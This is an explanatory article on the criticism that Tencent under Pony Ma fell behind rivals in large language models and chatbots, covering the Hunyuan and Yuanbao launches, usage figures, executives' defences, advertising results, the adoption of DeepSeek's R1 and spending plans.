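# The criticism that Pony Ma left Tencent behind in AI, and Tencent's responses

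## The charge that Tencent was late, 2023 to 2024

Tencent is a Chinese internet company based in Shenzhen. Its co-founder and chief executive is Ma Huateng, better known in English as Pony Ma. The company is the world's largest video game publisher and runs WeChat (Weixin in China), a messaging, payments and services app with more than a billion users. From 2023 onwards, journalists and analysts argued that Tencent had fallen behind in large language models, the programs that run chatbots such as ChatGPT and learn to predict and produce language from very large amounts of text. Ma and his executives answered that being first mattered little. Opinion shifted in their favour in early 2025 but turned against them again in 2026, when Ma conceded that Tencent had been slow.

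The critics compared Tencent with three similar companies: Baidu, which runs a search engine; Alibaba, which grew out of online shopping; and ByteDance, which owns TikTok and its Chinese sister app Douyin. Later they added startups, especially Moonshot AI, which makes the chatbot Kimi.

The chatbot boom came after a bad year for Tencent. Su (2024), who covers the company for the research firm Morningstar, puts its 2022 revenue at 554.6 billion yuan, down 1% from the year before, and its operating income at 102.8 billion yuan, down 11%. Management was cutting costs, and selling, general and administrative expenses fell by about 5%, but total research and development spending rose by 18%.

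### The release dates

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Baidu followed with Ernie Bot on 16 March 2023, according to 环球网's *清华大模型报告:文心一言4.0整体表现亮眼* (2024), an article very friendly to Baidu. Alibaba released its model, Tongyi Qianwen, around April, and the AI company SenseTime released a chatbot around the same time, according to The Millennial Source's *Tencent plans to unveil a proprietary AI model this year* (2023).

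Tencent was already at work by then. Deng's *Tencent’s ChatGPT rival gets special task force of executives* relayed a report from early 2023 that Zhang Zhengyou, the head of the company's AI Lab, was leading a team to build a chatbot. In August 2023 employees began testing Hunyuan, Tencent's own family of models, internally. On 7 September Tencent released Hunyuan to businesses, which could test it and build applications on it through the company's cloud service. Executives called it a foundation model, a large general model that can serve as the base for many products. Tencent did not release Yuanbao, its chatbot app for ordinary users, until 30 May 2024.

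Tencent released a model a little under six months after Ernie Bot and an app more than fourteen months after it. Critics did not always say which delay they meant, and the case that the app was late is much stronger.

### What the critics said at the time

The simplest criticism was that Tencent started late. When the internal tests began, the technology news site TechNode wrote that Tencent had "finally" started, several months after Alibaba and Baidu, and it made the same comparison at the September launch. *Tencent unveils large language model* (Cheng, 2023), an article in the state-owned China Daily, listed Tencent as the latest company to introduce a model, after Baidu, Alibaba, ByteDance and the retailer JD. At the launch, Tencent vice-president Jiang Jie said that China had more than 130 large language models by the end of July. That number confirms that Tencent was late, but it also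 suggests that a few months' lead was worth little, if so many companies could produce some kind of model so quickly.

In an August 2023 report that ran as Caixin Global's *Tencent Says AI Model Coming This Year Is Among China’s Best* (2023), Bloomberg described Tencent as "perceived as trailing some of its domestic peers", partly because the company had said little about its efforts. Bloomberg did not say who held that view. Four months later, after Hunyuan's release, China Money Network's *Consistent with Its Reserved Style, Tencent’s Large Language Model Hunyuan* (2023) still described the company as "reserved". In mid-2024, the Chinese technology outlet GeekPark (极客公园 (2024)) introduced an interview with Liu Yuhong, the head of Hunyuan, by remarking that a company with Tencent's resources had seemed "too calm". Liu granted that outsiders saw no hurry and felt that Hunyuan had come out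 rather late, but said the pace inside the company was very tense.

Tencent is habitually quiet, so its silence was weak evidence about the state of its model. The newsletter AI Proem's *Tencent’s AI Strategy and WAIC Product Launches* later attributed this habit to each business group handling its own publicity and nobody at the top pushing for a high profile. Tencent would probably have looked behind in 2023 even if its model had been as good as Baidu's.

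The lack of a consumer app was a more solid complaint, because anyone could check it. On launch day, Cao (2023) reported in *Tencent unveils Hunyuan foundation AI model for enterprises* that the public debut of Tencent's chatbot remained on hold. Caixin Global also described the model as business-focused in its headline, *Tencent Unveils Business-Focused AI as Race With China Peers Heats Up* (2023). In October, the South China Morning Post's *Tencent using Hunyuan AI model in 180 services* called Tencent "more cautious" about public release. Tencent's chatbot, Hunyuan Assistant, was still closed to the public. Liu dates the assistant, a mini-program (a small app that runs inside WeChat), to September 2023, so it seems to have existed for some time before most people could use it.

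Liu also told GeekPark why the app took so long. The team had set out to build a good foundation model for Tencent's own businesses, not a consumer product. The mini-program came later and worked badly because incoming chats kept interrupting people's conversations with the AI. The team built a separate app only after that.

Zhang (2024), in *China's Tencent to Launch New LLM App for Public Use*, announced Yuanbao as Tencent's first LLM app for the public, and commentators treated its arrival two weeks later as overdue. Dong (2024), in *Tencent launches AI app Yuanbao*, called it a "belated entry" and wrote that Tencent had at last chosen to compete head-on. Huang (2024), in *Tencent is about to start the "AI era for all"*, also used the word "finally", but remarked that nobody had yet won. Even a review on Tencent's own news site, 丸丸柚贝's *互联网大厂 AI App 大横评*, said that all four big companies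 now had an app at last. It rated Yuanbao second of the four for features and ease of use, behind Alibaba's app and ahead of Baidu's and ByteDance's, though Tencent's ownership of the site is a reason to discount that ranking a little.

The fullest criticism came from the Chinese business outlet 36Kr, in an article that appeared in English as KrASIA's *Tencent unveils AI upgrades to keep pace with tech rivals* shortly before the app's release. The article said Tencent had "finally entered the scene" and should expect "considerable turbulence" in a market where Ernie Bot, Tongyi Qianwen, Kimi and Zhipu AI's chatbot already had a place. It also pointed to a technical lag. Rivals large and small had been competing over how much text a model could take in at once, and Hunyuan caught up only in May 2024, with a version that could handle more than 380,000 characters. The article contrasted ByteDance,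 which released many consumer apps, with Tencent, which took its models to its own products first and then to industries such as finance and healthcare. It also called ByteDance's progress cautious, which is hard to reconcile with later portrayals of the company as racing ahead.

### How few people used Yuanbao

Complaints about user numbers came last, because there was little to count before Yuanbao. Dong compared the new app with Baidu's Ernie Bot, which had 200 million users, and ByteDance's chatbot Doubao, which had 26 million monthly active users, meaning people who opened it at least once in the month. The Ernie Bot figure is a cumulative total since March 2023, so it makes Ernie Bot look far more popular than it was. Peng's *China's AI App Monthly Active Users Hit 100 Million in November* cites data from the firm QuestMobile showing that Ernie Bot had about 10 million monthly users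 in both June and November 2024.

So the early starter did not keep its lead. iResearch (2024), another firm that tracks app use, found that Doubao overtook Ernie Bot in June. By November Doubao had 56 million monthly users and Kimi had about 22 million, up from 4.6 million five months before. Kimi's rise supports the view that launching early did not secure a lasting lead, since a young startup had reached second place. Analysts at Bloomberg Intelligence, quoted in Fortune (2024), took Kimi as a sign of "the sector's low barrier to entry". But Kimi's rise also supports the criticism of Tencent, because if a startup could do that, Tencent could have too.

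Peng's article does not mention Yuanbao, Tencent's chatbot, which was far behind its main rivals. In January 2025, people used Yuanbao on about 926,000 devices, compared with 48.2 million for Doubao and 17.0 million for Kimi, according to 李 (2025), a later iResearch report. Yuanbao came last of the nine Chinese AI apps compared, behind even the little-known chatbots of the speech-technology firm iFlytek and the games company Kunlun Tech. The number of devices is not the number of users, and the two research firms' figures are not exactly comparable, but no difference in method could explain the fifty-to-one gap between Doubao and Yuanbao.

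A lack of reach could not explain Tencent's lag in chatbots either. QuestMobile's research director, Chen Yan, attributed the strength of Doubao and Ernie Bot to the large products that bring them users: ByteDance's short videos, with more than 700 million people a month, and Baidu's search, with 600 million. Tencent's WeChat had nearly 1.4 billion. Yuanbao could search the articles that companies and writers publish on WeChat, which outside search engines could not reach directly, but Tencent had not yet tied the app closely to WeChat itself. Liu said this was because even a small change to WeChat might affect hundreds of millions of people.

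These numbers are less damaging to Tencent because the market was still small in the spring of 2024. According to the summary attached to Caixin Global's *Tencent Joins the Chatbot Race with Launch of ‘Yuanbao’* (2024), generative AI apps in China had 73.8 million users in March, about 6% of mobile internet users. Most of Tencent's potential users had not yet chosen a chatbot.

### State approval and ByteDance's own late start

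Chinese companies need state approval before they can offer a chatbot to the public, so Tencent was less far behind in 2023 than it looks. *Large language model development in China thrives, but geopolitics may spell trouble*, a commentary from MERICS, a German research institute on China, blames the rules for the whole Chinese industry's late start. The first eight approved models, including Baidu's Ernie Bot, reached the general public only in August 2023. Baidu's release in March had been limited, and The Millennial Source found it a bit disappointing.

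Tencent's own approval came soon after. TechNode dates it to within days of Hunyuan's debut in September, while the South China Morning Post reports that the bot was on the approved list in late August. On either date, Tencent got permission to serve the public at most a few weeks after Baidu. This is a fair defence for the spring and summer of 2023, but it doesn't explain why Tencent still offered no separate app for about eight months after it had permission.

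Even ByteDance, the company with China's most popular chatbot, was slow to respond to ChatGPT, by its chief executive's account. Lim (2024), in *ByteDance CEO is mad at his employees for missing the AI wave*, reported a speech in which the chief executive, Liang Rubo, told staff that they were "not sensitive enough to external changes" and had only begun to talk about ChatGPT in 2023. ByteDance launched Doubao in August 2023, five months after Ernie Bot and only weeks before Hunyuan. However, ByteDance released a consumer app straight away, while Tencent spent the same months connecting Hunyuan to its existing products.

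### Hunyuan's launch claims and the early rankings

Hunyuan came late, but Tencent said it was a good model. At the launch, the company said Hunyuan had more than 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and was trained on more than 2 trillion tokens (words and pieces of words). Both figures measure scale and are weak evidence of quality. Cheng reports that Jiang claimed Hunyuan beat OpenAI's GPT-4 at writing long Chinese texts and solving certain maths problems. An agency report in TechCentral says the comparison was with ChatGPT, and adds a claim that Hunyuan made up false information 30% less often than Meta's Llama 2. The same report noted that nobody had independently verified these claims. In October Tencent announced that an improved Hunyuan surpassed GPT-3.5 in Chinese. GPT-3.5 is the weaker predecessor of GPT-4, so the GPT-4 claim in September must have held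 for a narrow set of tasks at best.

Independent benchmarks, which compare models on a fixed set of questions, took a while to include Hunyuan. 新华社研究院's *人工智能大模型体验报告2.0* (2023), a 500-question test by the state news agency's research institute, came out a month before Hunyuan's launch and singled out iFlytek, Baidu, SenseTime and Zhipu for praise. In January 2024 three researchers at the University of Hong Kong tested 14 models on more than 1,700 questions in Chinese (蒋, 李 and 苗 (2024), *中文语境下的人工智能大语言模型评测*). Baidu's Ernie Bot 4.0 came first with 74.6 points out of 100, a point ahead of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, and Alibaba's model came third with 73.0. The researchers chose mainstream models that they could reach through a programming interface. Hunyuan, launched four months earlier, was not among them, which reflects its standing more than its quality.

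The first ranking to include Tencent's Hunyuan model placed it quite favourably. In April 2024, SuperCLUE, a benchmark from a team of Chinese university researchers, tested 32 models on 2,194 questions, with other AI models as judges. The team checked a sample of the marks by hand and found them about 94% reliable. According to ChinAI's *One Year of Ranking Chinese Large Language Models* (2024), the past year's results showed a first tier of Chinese models taking shape, which included Hunyuan, Baidu's and Alibaba's models, and those of four startups. GPT-4 Turbo still led the best Chinese entries by more than four points. Later in 2024 Tencent released Hunyuan-Large, a model anyone could download, and *Mixture of Experts Pulls Ahead* reported that it outscored the largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1 on a range of tests.

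On this evidence, the model had roughly caught up with its Chinese rivals within eight months of its release, but the app had not. A later finding that Tencent had trained Hunyuan to score well on benchmarks casts some doubt on the scores.

### Analysts, and the question of Ma's part

Investment analysts were calmer than the press. The day after Caixin carried Bloomberg's report on Tencent as a laggard, Morningstar's *Tencent* (2023) kept its long-term growth assumptions and its valuation of 704 Hong Kong dollars a share. Su's valuation was still 704 in November 2024, and Su's note listed WeChat's shops and search as opportunities without mentioning a lag in AI. In *混元大模型 C 端 APP“元宝”上线，腾讯生态价值凸显*, 张 and 陈 (2024) of the brokerage Guosen Securities compared Yuanbao with Kimi the day after Yuanbao's release. They preferred Yuanbao's search answers for their clearer logic, found Kimi's summaries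 better organised but Yuanbao's closer to the question, and kept their rating of "outperform". These analysts were valuing a company that earned its money from games, advertising and payments, rather than judging who had the best model, so a late chatbot made little difference to their assessments.

Reporters who did complain of lateness wrote about what Tencent had released and when, and mentioned Ma mostly as the person who had set the pace. VCPost's *China’s Tencent Joins Competitive Chatbot Market With New 'Yuanbao' AI Assistant* (2024), which drew on the South China Morning Post, called the launch "a bit late" but in line with Ma's earlier hints that the company would take its time. The best known of these hints was a comparison with the invention of the light bulb. In January 2024 BusinessLIVE's *Tencent chief says gaming business under threat catching up in AI* (2024), a Reuters story,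 reported wider concern over whether Tencent could remain China's leading technology company. In the speech it covered, Ma spoke more harshly of Tencent's games than of its AI, where he said the company was "not too behind".

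## How Ma and his executives defended a slower approach

Tencent first explained its plans for generative AI on 22 March 2023, six days after Baidu released Ernie Bot. Its president, Martin Lau, said the company would "try to do it right rather than do it in a rush", as Deng and Qu reported in *Tencent eyes its own ChatGPT-style service for super app WeChat*. Over the following year, Lau, Ma and their colleagues also argued that AI would be more useful in Tencent's existing products than as a separate product, and later that Tencent had caught up.

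### Why Lau and Ma saw no need to hurry

Lau defended the slower approach by pointing to the kind of business Tencent runs. According to a transcript of Tencent's results call, the company's answer about ChatGPT was that messaging and games mostly connect people with other people, so generative AI could improve them but not easily disrupt them. Search was more exposed because it involves a person dealing with a machine. By this reasoning, Tencent did not need to hurry as the search company Baidu did. Lau called the chatbot an opportunity to build over time and "not a business threat that we have to tackle immediately", according to Nikkei Asia's *Tencent taps AI technology amid first annual revenue drop*. Lau also said that Tencent had stockpiled enough chips to build its model.

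Lau was right about the immediate threat. In 2023, WeChat's user numbers rose 2% and Tencent's revenue rose 10%. But on the same call, Tencent said its model could help it expand into services where people interact with machines, such as digital assistants. Tencent was new to those services, so the strength of its messaging business was no reason to wait.

An executive also said on the call that building a large model carried a fixed cost that every competitor would have to pay, and that Tencent was committed to paying it and could do so without much damage to its margins. Tencent was starting from a low level of spending. Its capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets such as servers and data centres) was 5.7 billion yuan in the last quarter of 2022, down 52% from a year earlier, though most of that quarter came before ChatGPT, so the figure doesn't contradict the commitment. The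 executive was also talking about the near term, and the cost of running a chatbot grows as more people use it.

Ma took up the theme at the annual shareholder meeting on Wednesday, 17 May 2023, a date confirmed by Tencent's *Poll Results for the 2023 Annual General Meeting* (2023). *China's Big Tech bosses take different business approaches towards generative AI* (Deng and Jiang) also puts the meeting on a Wednesday, but *Pony Ma* (Li, 2023) puts it on a Thursday.

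Ma told shareholders that Tencent had at first seen AI as a once-in-a-decade opportunity, but now saw it as one that comes once in several hundred years, like electricity. Over such a long period, he said, "introducing the light bulb a month earlier wasn't that important". A solid base of algorithms, computing power and data mattered more, and uses for them mattered most. He said that Tencent was in no rush to show unfinished products, and that many companies were moving too fast, "trying to boost their share prices". Both articles took these remarks from the Chinese news outlet The Paper, and neither reports Ma naming a company. Deng and Jiang contrasted his caution with the speed of Baidu and Alibaba.

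The delay for Tencent's app lasted more than a year, much longer than the month Ma mentioned. Still, Ma had a point that an early start has limited value, since Ernie Bot did not keep its lead. Liu Yuhong, the head of Hunyuan, made a similar point about models in an interview published by GeekPark (2024). Liu said the team had correctly predicted that the big Chinese companies' models would be about equally good within a year.

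Liu also gave a technical reason for the pace. Tencent built Hunyuan from scratch and never considered starting from someone else's open model. The team aimed to match GPT-3.5 before trying to match its successors, because it thought that copying the latest design without repeating the earlier experiments would probably fail. Liu compared this to constructing a building, where you still have to build the first five floors even if a rival has reached the sixth, though you can build them faster. Tencent departed from this approach in its products in early 2025, when it put DeepSeek's open model into its own apps.

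The most damaging evidence against the timing argument is Ma's own admission in January 2026 that Tencent had been slow and that its AI infrastructure was a weak spot, reported in *Tencent's Pony Ma Finally Throws Down the Gauntlet in AI Battlefield* (Sun, 2026). In 2023 he had excused a late product by saying that the foundations mattered more, but the foundations turned out to be weak too. Tencent was still using the argument in June 2026, when its chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, answered critics by saying that "AI is a long-term game", according to *Tencent Pushes Back on AI Lag Criticism, Calling AI a 'Long-Term Game'* (Zheng and Liao). The company had used almost the same words on the March 2023 call.

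### AI inside existing products

Lau and Ma both called AI a "growth multiplier", meaning it would help businesses Tencent already had. Lau's examples included better-targeted advertising, cheaper content and tools to help outside developers write WeChat mini-programs faster. If Tencent then developed a good chatbot, it could immediately offer it to users of WeChat and QQ, its older messaging app.

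Tencent carried out the first part of this plan quickly. When it released Hunyuan in September 2023, it said it had connected the model to 50 of its own products. By October the South China Morning Post reported 180 services, and in mid-2024 Liu gave a figure of nearly 700. These counts are not quite comparable, because the last one covers internal businesses of every kind. Liu's examples include customer service, programming and logo design as well as apps the public would recognise.

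The number of connections is also a poor measure of how useful the model was. Liu said about 70% of the internal teams used the standard model unmodified, while the rest needed a version with extra training for their task. Asked to grade the results, Liu said some uses were up to standard but most were only good enough for now.

Tencent's usage figures are hard to interpret. Liu put internal calls to the model at nearly 300 million. A couple of months later Si Xiao, a Tencent vice-president, put them at more than 100 billion a day (Si, 2024, in *Development trends of large models and Tencent's independent innovation practice*). Growth can't plausibly explain the difference. Si may have been counting the pieces of text the model processed rather than requests.

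Some of the individual uses were practical. Tencent Meeting's assistant could tell people who joined late what they had missed, and Si reported that its daily use had grown twentyfold in four months but gave no starting figure. Liu said the model had made customer service about 20% more effective, and that programmers accepted about 30% of the code it suggested. These gains were worthwhile, but people outside Tencent would hardly have noticed most of them, which helps explain why the company looked idle.

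Liu also wanted to serve internal teams first because their feedback improved the main model. Liu said it was better to learn to swim in a lake before going out to sea. The interviewer, Zhang Peng, objected that this might keep Tencent from learning from outside users and developers, and Liu agreed that outside users and developers would open up more possibilities. This is a real weakness in the argument, because summarising meetings for colleagues teaches a team only a limited amount about what millions of strangers will ask a chatbot.

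### What the advertising figures show

Advertising is the best place to test the "growth multiplier" claim, because small improvements in such a large business bring in a lot of money. Tencent's advertising revenue rose 20% in 2024. In 2023 it had risen 23%, to 101.5 billion yuan, according to Tencent's *Announcement of the Annual Results for the Year Ended 31 December 2023*. The company said an upgrade to its AI advertising system had raised revenue by making targeting much more accurate.

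That system was more than a renamed Hunyuan. An advertising platform has to predict how likely a person is to click on an advertisement or buy the product. Tencent had used neural networks in advertising since 2015 and large models since 2020, though Liu dated the start of its large advertising model to 2021. Either way, its work on large models for advertising began well before ChatGPT was released. By March 2023, when Hunyuan was still at an early stage, Tencent had introduced a new engine for targeting advertisements.

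Tencent also had more advertising space to sell, so revenue would have grown even with no improvement in AI. It credited the growth in 2023 to the upgraded system and to new space in WeChat's search and in Video Accounts, WeChat's short-video service. People spent more than twice as much time on Video Accounts in 2023 as in 2022.

Tencent's advertising revenue was already growing strongly before the company released Hunyuan, and there is little sign that growth jumped afterward. Tencent's figures imply that advertising revenue grew about 23% in the first nine months of 2023, nearly all of which preceded the release, and 21% in the last quarter. These figures don't rule out a contribution from Hunyuan, because the model was new and growth in the two periods was measured from different starting points.

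Si offered more direct evidence, saying that images generated from other images by Tencent's AI advertising tool raised the average click-through rate by 15%. Si did not say how many advertisements used such images, so the effect on total revenue is unclear. The result also concerns image generation, not the language models in which Tencent supposedly lagged.

The advertising record therefore supports Lau's general claim that AI could make Tencent's existing businesses grow faster. But it does not answer the critics well, because they were complaining about the lack of a chatbot. Tencent could have improved its advertising without delaying a chatbot, except to the extent that both needed the same engineers and chips. There was some trade-off, since Liu said that supporting internal teams had slowed external releases.

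### Ma's claim that Tencent had caught up

On 29 January 2024, Tencent held its first in-person annual staff meeting in four years, according to *Tencent Annual Conference* (Huang, 2024). Ma told employees there, "We can finally follow the pace of the first-tier companies." BusinessLIVE took the remarks from extracts in the Chinese outlet Jiemian, and a person with direct knowledge of the speech confirmed them. By saying "finally", Ma in effect accepted that the critics had been right about 2023 and claimed only that Tencent was no longer far behind.

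Tencent was bolder with investors. In its annual results, published that March, it said that Hunyuan had become "a top-tier foundation model" that was especially good at reasoning and long conversations. It cited no test, but outside rankings soon gave the claim some support. SuperCLUE ranked Hunyuan favourably in April, and in August a related benchmark for models that understand images as well as text put it first among Chinese models, only slightly behind OpenAI's GPT-4o, according to Si.

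In January, Ma also predicted that no massive "AI-native" application, one built around AI from the start, was likely to appear within one or two years. He said Tencent should therefore concentrate on putting Hunyuan into its businesses and not hurry to turn AI into products. This forecast was the main commercial reason for not rushing out a chatbot, and it proved wrong. By December 2025, ByteDance's Doubao had 155 million weekly users, according to the QuestMobile figures that Sun cites, though it was still small compared with WeChat and Ma had not said what would count as massive.

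### Entering late and winning

In late 2025, the investor Zhu Xiaohu made a more ambitious case for patience. According to Sun, Zhu said that in twenty years Tencent had never burned money on early experiments in a market. Instead, he said, it waited until the market was clear, then used small product improvements and its enormous audience to climb from fifth or sixth place to first. Zhu thought Tencent had not yet made its move in AI, and concluded that the contest in China was still at an early stage.

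Tencent had launched Yuanbao a year and a half earlier, and if that launch does not count as a move, no poor result can count against the theory. Zhu's history is also selective. Tencent came late to short video, and in March 2023 Nikkei Asia reported that people spent about 30 minutes a day on its service, 30% of the figure for Douyin and its rival Kuaishou. In online shopping, Huang cites industry estimates that sales through Video Accounts may have passed 300 billion yuan in 2023, compared with more than a trillion on the larger video platforms. Video Accounts became a good business and a source of advertising growth without coming first, which may be a better guide to what a late start in AI could bring.

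Sun, writing for the Chinese business outlet TMTPost, accepted that the strategy had worked in games, social networking and content but argued that large models were different because an early lead grows. More computing power, more data and better researchers produce a better model, which attracts users and investment that pay for more of all three. Sun compared AI to a high-speed railway, which a country has to start building long before it needs the trains. Sun also wrote that Tencent's habit of putting business needs first had made it less attractive to leading researchers.

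The snowball argument is weaker than it sounds when applied to users. It does not fit Baidu's experience, and Sun's own article reports that DeepSeek had overtaken Yuanbao and that Alibaba's new Qianwen app was quickly catching up with it. People will evidently switch chatbots, or at least try another one. The argument is stronger for computing power and research staff, because a company can't assemble them in a few weeks once it decides that the market is clear. Ma's admission about infrastructure supports Sun on this point.

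Tencent's investments in other companies' models served as a hedge. In 2024 it was among the investors in talks to fund Moonshot AI, the maker of Kimi, at a valuation of $3 billion, according to The Information's *Tencent, Alibaba Place Bets on Startups Racing to Become China's OpenAI*. Such a stake would let Tencent profit if a startup beat Hunyuan, but would not give it control of the startup's model. Tencent would also pay more for having waited, because Alibaba and others had invested a few months earlier at a valuation of about $1.5 billion.

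### Whether safety was a reason for the delay

In May 2023, Ma gave commercial and technical reasons for the slower approach. He said that the opportunity would last a long time, that Tencent needed a solid base and practical uses for the technology, and that he disliked showing unfinished work. He did not say that releasing a chatbot might be dangerous.

Lau told analysts that week that AI rules were necessary and that the debate was not specific to China. But Lau also described the Chinese government as generally supportive of innovation, and did not connect the need for rules with Tencent's own timetable. At Hunyuan's launch, Dowson Tong, the head of Tencent's cloud business, mentioned privacy and the protection of proprietary data when explaining the focus on business customers. Liu listed control and security among the reasons for building the model from scratch, which was the closest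 any of them came to giving safety as a reason for slower work. The South China Morning Post noted that chatbots can produce politically sensitive answers, which would have been a good reason for caution in China, but Tencent did not offer this explanation.

By contrast, Si's September 2024 paper warns against blindly exaggerating risks that might arise in future, though it supports research on keeping models in line with human values. Si wanted China's AI law to be a "development law" that added no new safety hurdles to the existing rules on content and data and encouraged companies to release products as soon as possible.

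## Why opinion turned in Tencent's favour after DeepSeek

In January 2025, Yuanbao was still one of the least used AI apps in China. On 20 January, the Chinese startup DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, which works through a problem in steps before answering. R1 rivalled OpenAI's models, and anyone could download it. By early March, Tencent had added R1 to Yuanbao, and the app was the most downloaded free iPhone app in China.

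### How R1 changed the argument

Much of the earlier criticism assumed that a company needed its own leading model to offer a leading chatbot. After DeepSeek released R1, however, any company with enough chips could run one of the best models in China without having trained it, so model quality no longer did much to distinguish one app from another.

In April 2025, the Hong Kong financial news site Finet published a commentary by the investment research firm Dolphin Research that made this argument at length. Dolphin thought that R1 had put China's big technology companies at roughly the same starting point. In its view, benchmark scores now mattered much less, and companies were competing to give people occasions to use AI, which favoured those that already had a huge audience. Dolphin's example was Doubao, which had pulled clearly ahead within a year without having the best model. The firm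 expected the final contest to be between Tencent and ByteDance.

DeepSeek was so popular that it ran short of servers and withheld some services for a time, as Fortune reported in February. Tencent could offer the full version of R1 free on its own servers and combine it with articles and videos from WeChat.

But R1 was available to everyone else too. Chen and Zheng (2025), in *Tencent, ByteDance, Other Chinese Tech Giants Embrace DeepSeek*, reported that Tencent's and ByteDance's cloud services were offering DeepSeek's models by 5 February, and Baidu soon announced that it would add DeepSeek to its search engine. R1 removed a disadvantage for Tencent but didn't give it a lead. It also didn't necessarily make competing cheaper. Dolphin pointed out that an assistant needs more computing power as its use grows, and that winning users also costs money.

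### What Tencent did between January and April

Tencent began by reorganising its teams and products. In January it moved Yuanbao from its engineering division to its cloud division. In February it moved three more products there, including QQ Browser, which had more than 430 million monthly users, according to Yicai Global's *Tencent to Move QQ Browser, Ima, Other Key Products to Cloud Unit*. In April it set up separate departments for language models and for multimodal models, which also handle images or sound, according to Caixin Global's *Tencent restructures AI unit* (2025).

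Tencent added R1 to Yuanbao on 13 February. Three days later it confirmed a small test of R1 in WeChat's search bar (Cheng, 2025, *WeChat tests DeepSeek's R1 model integration*). On 17 February it also began offering some Yuanbao users its own reasoning model, Hunyuan T1, as an alternative to R1, and two days later it opened T1 to everyone. At the end of the month it released Hunyuan Turbo S, a model built for quick answers, with test results that showed it was competitive with DeepSeek's V3.

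Yuanbao overtook Doubao in Apple's Chinese download chart on 22 February and reached first place on 3 March, according to TechNode's *Tencent's Yuanbao tops Apple's China App Store, surpassing DeepSeek* (2025). But the chart counts new installations, and Tencent was spending heavily to get them. *Riding the DeepSeek wave*, Lu's article for Jiemian, cites figures from the data firm DataEye showing that Doubao and Kimi had each advertised two to three times as much as Yuanbao until 15 February. Within days Yuanbao was the most heavily advertised of the three. Tencent also bought advertisements on Baidu that appeared when people searched for "deepseek". When the test in WeChat search overloaded, WeChat sent people to download Yuanbao instead.

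The cost is unclear. TechNode put the advertising at 2.81 billion yuan over 27 days, but that may well be too high, since it would be more than a quarter of Tencent's total spending on selling and marketing in the last three months of 2024.

### The March 2025 results call

Tencent published its annual results on 19 March. Its executives said Yuanbao's daily users had risen more than twentyfold between February and March. This made it the third-largest AI app in China by daily users, according to Lu's *Tencent reports robust 2024 results with strong Q4, doubling down on AI*.

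The twentyfold rise started from a very low base. If February began near iResearch's January figure, the rise would give at most about 18.5 million devices, still less than half of Doubao's January total. Martin Lau acknowledged the heavy initial spending and told Jiemian that the company was watching how many new users stayed. "Right now, the numbers look good," he said. Lu's article gives no retention figures.

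According to Tencent's *Announcement of the Annual Results for the Year Ended 31 December 2024* (2025), capital expenditure was 76.76 billion yuan in 2024, more than three times the 23.9 billion of 2023. Nearly half of it, 36.6 billion, came in the last quarter, when Tencent bought large numbers of AI chips. News reports also said that Tencent spent 39 billion yuan on AI that quarter. The accounts give that figure as the cash Tencent paid for capital expenditure, so it is the same spending measured differently.

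Lau promised 2025 capital expenditure in the "low teens" as a percentage of revenue, up from about 12% in 2024, so spending would grow little faster than revenue. Reuters noted that this meant a slowdown, in a report carried by Dunya News as *Tencent joins China's AI spending race with 2025 capex boost*. Dolphin and Morningstar both estimated the spending at about 90 billion yuan. Morningstar called that a 30% increase, but it is only 17% more than Tencent spent in 2024. Alibaba had promised at least 380 billion over three years, or about 127 billion a year, and ByteDance planned more than 150 billion for 2025 alone.

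A JPMorgan analyst raised the slowdown on the call. James Mitchell, Tencent's chief strategy officer, defended the plan by saying that DeepSeek had ended the belief that each new generation of models would need ten times as many chips as the last, and that the chips Tencent had bought in late 2024 should largely cover its needs for 2025. He added that Tencent had spent more in the fourth quarter than any other listed Chinese technology company. That comparison excludes ByteDance, which is not listed.

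Mitchell's first claim was reasonable about training, since DeepSeek had built R1 with much less computing power than people thought necessary. But that is little evidence of how much is needed for inference, the work of running a model to answer users. Tencent was giving away a reasoning model, which does a lot of computing for each answer, while paying to attract more users, and the WeChat test had already overloaded. Lau allowed for this by saying that Tencent could raise its spending if demand grew. Instead, Dolphin Research's *Tencent (Minutes)* (2025) records that Tencent lowered its spending guidance for the year in November, after changes in chip supply had held spending down.

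### Ma's comparison with games

Ma used the results to explain why Tencent was promoting another company's model when it had its own. He told reporters that Tencent had adopted a "dual-core technical strategy", according to Fortune's *Tencent quickens AI spending after sales grew fastest since 2023* (2025). He compared it with Tencent's games business, which develops its own games and publishes others licensed from other companies, and said the two kinds complement each other and give users the best experience. He also said he admired DeepSeek's openness and efficiency.

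The comparison explains Tencent's attitude well. One of its successes in 2024 was Dungeon & Fighter Mobile, a licensed game made by the South Korean company Nexon, and using another company's game did not hurt Tencent's reputation. Dolphin saw an advantage in Tencent's habit of letting inside and outside projects compete for the same resources. Alibaba and ByteDance, by contrast, kept DeepSeek out of their main AI apps and relied on their own models.

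The comparison with game publishing fails because Tencent had no exclusive right to R1. A publisher that licenses a game usually gets the sole right to sell it in a country, so players who want the game have to come to that publisher. Anyone who came to Yuanbao for DeepSeek could leave for any other app that offered it, including DeepSeek's own. Tencent therefore still needed a good model of its own, and Lau said on the same day that it would invest more in Hunyuan.

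### How far investors and analysts changed their minds

Tencent's shares rose nearly 4% on 17 February, the first trading day after the WeChat test became public, while the Hong Kong index barely moved, according to The Standard's *Tencent shares surge as DeepSeek joins WeChat*. They reached their highest price since 2021. Baidu was also adding DeepSeek to its search engine, but its shares were down more than 5% that day, according to China Daily's *Tencent shares touch three-year high after DeepSeek trial begins* (2025). This fits the idea that investors were rewarding Tencent for its audience, not just for using DeepSeek. R1 might strengthen WeChat, but it also made Baidu's early work on models less valuable.

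However, a single day's share price is weak evidence. Tencent's shares had already risen more than 70% in a year, helped by successful games, and Chinese technology shares in general were rising. By the time of the results, Tencent was up about 30% since the start of 2025, but Alibaba, which had a popular model, was up more than 70%. Investors evidently still placed a high value on owning a good model.

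Tencent's shares fell 3.8% on 20 March, the day after the results, Zheng reported in *Tencent Drops Despite Harnessing AI to Drive 68% Surge in Annual Profit*. Dolphin blamed the fall on how Tencent planned to use its money. Tencent intended to buy back at least HK$80 billion of its own shares in 2025, compared with about HK$112 billion in 2024. Even with a higher dividend, total payments to shareholders would fall from about HK$144 billion to HK$121 billion. This disappointed shareholders, and Tencent's spending plans also disappointed investors in Chinese chip and data centre suppliers, who had hoped it would spend 120 billion yuan.

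Dolphin thought the plan was bolder than it looked. On Tencent's earlier guidance, 2024 spending should have been only 50 to 55 billion yuan, and the rest was an emergency purchase late in the year. If that extra 20 billion or so counts towards 2025, the 2025 budget is about 110 billion, double the original 2024 budget. This count is generous, but it fits Mitchell's statement that Tencent had bought much of what it needed in advance.

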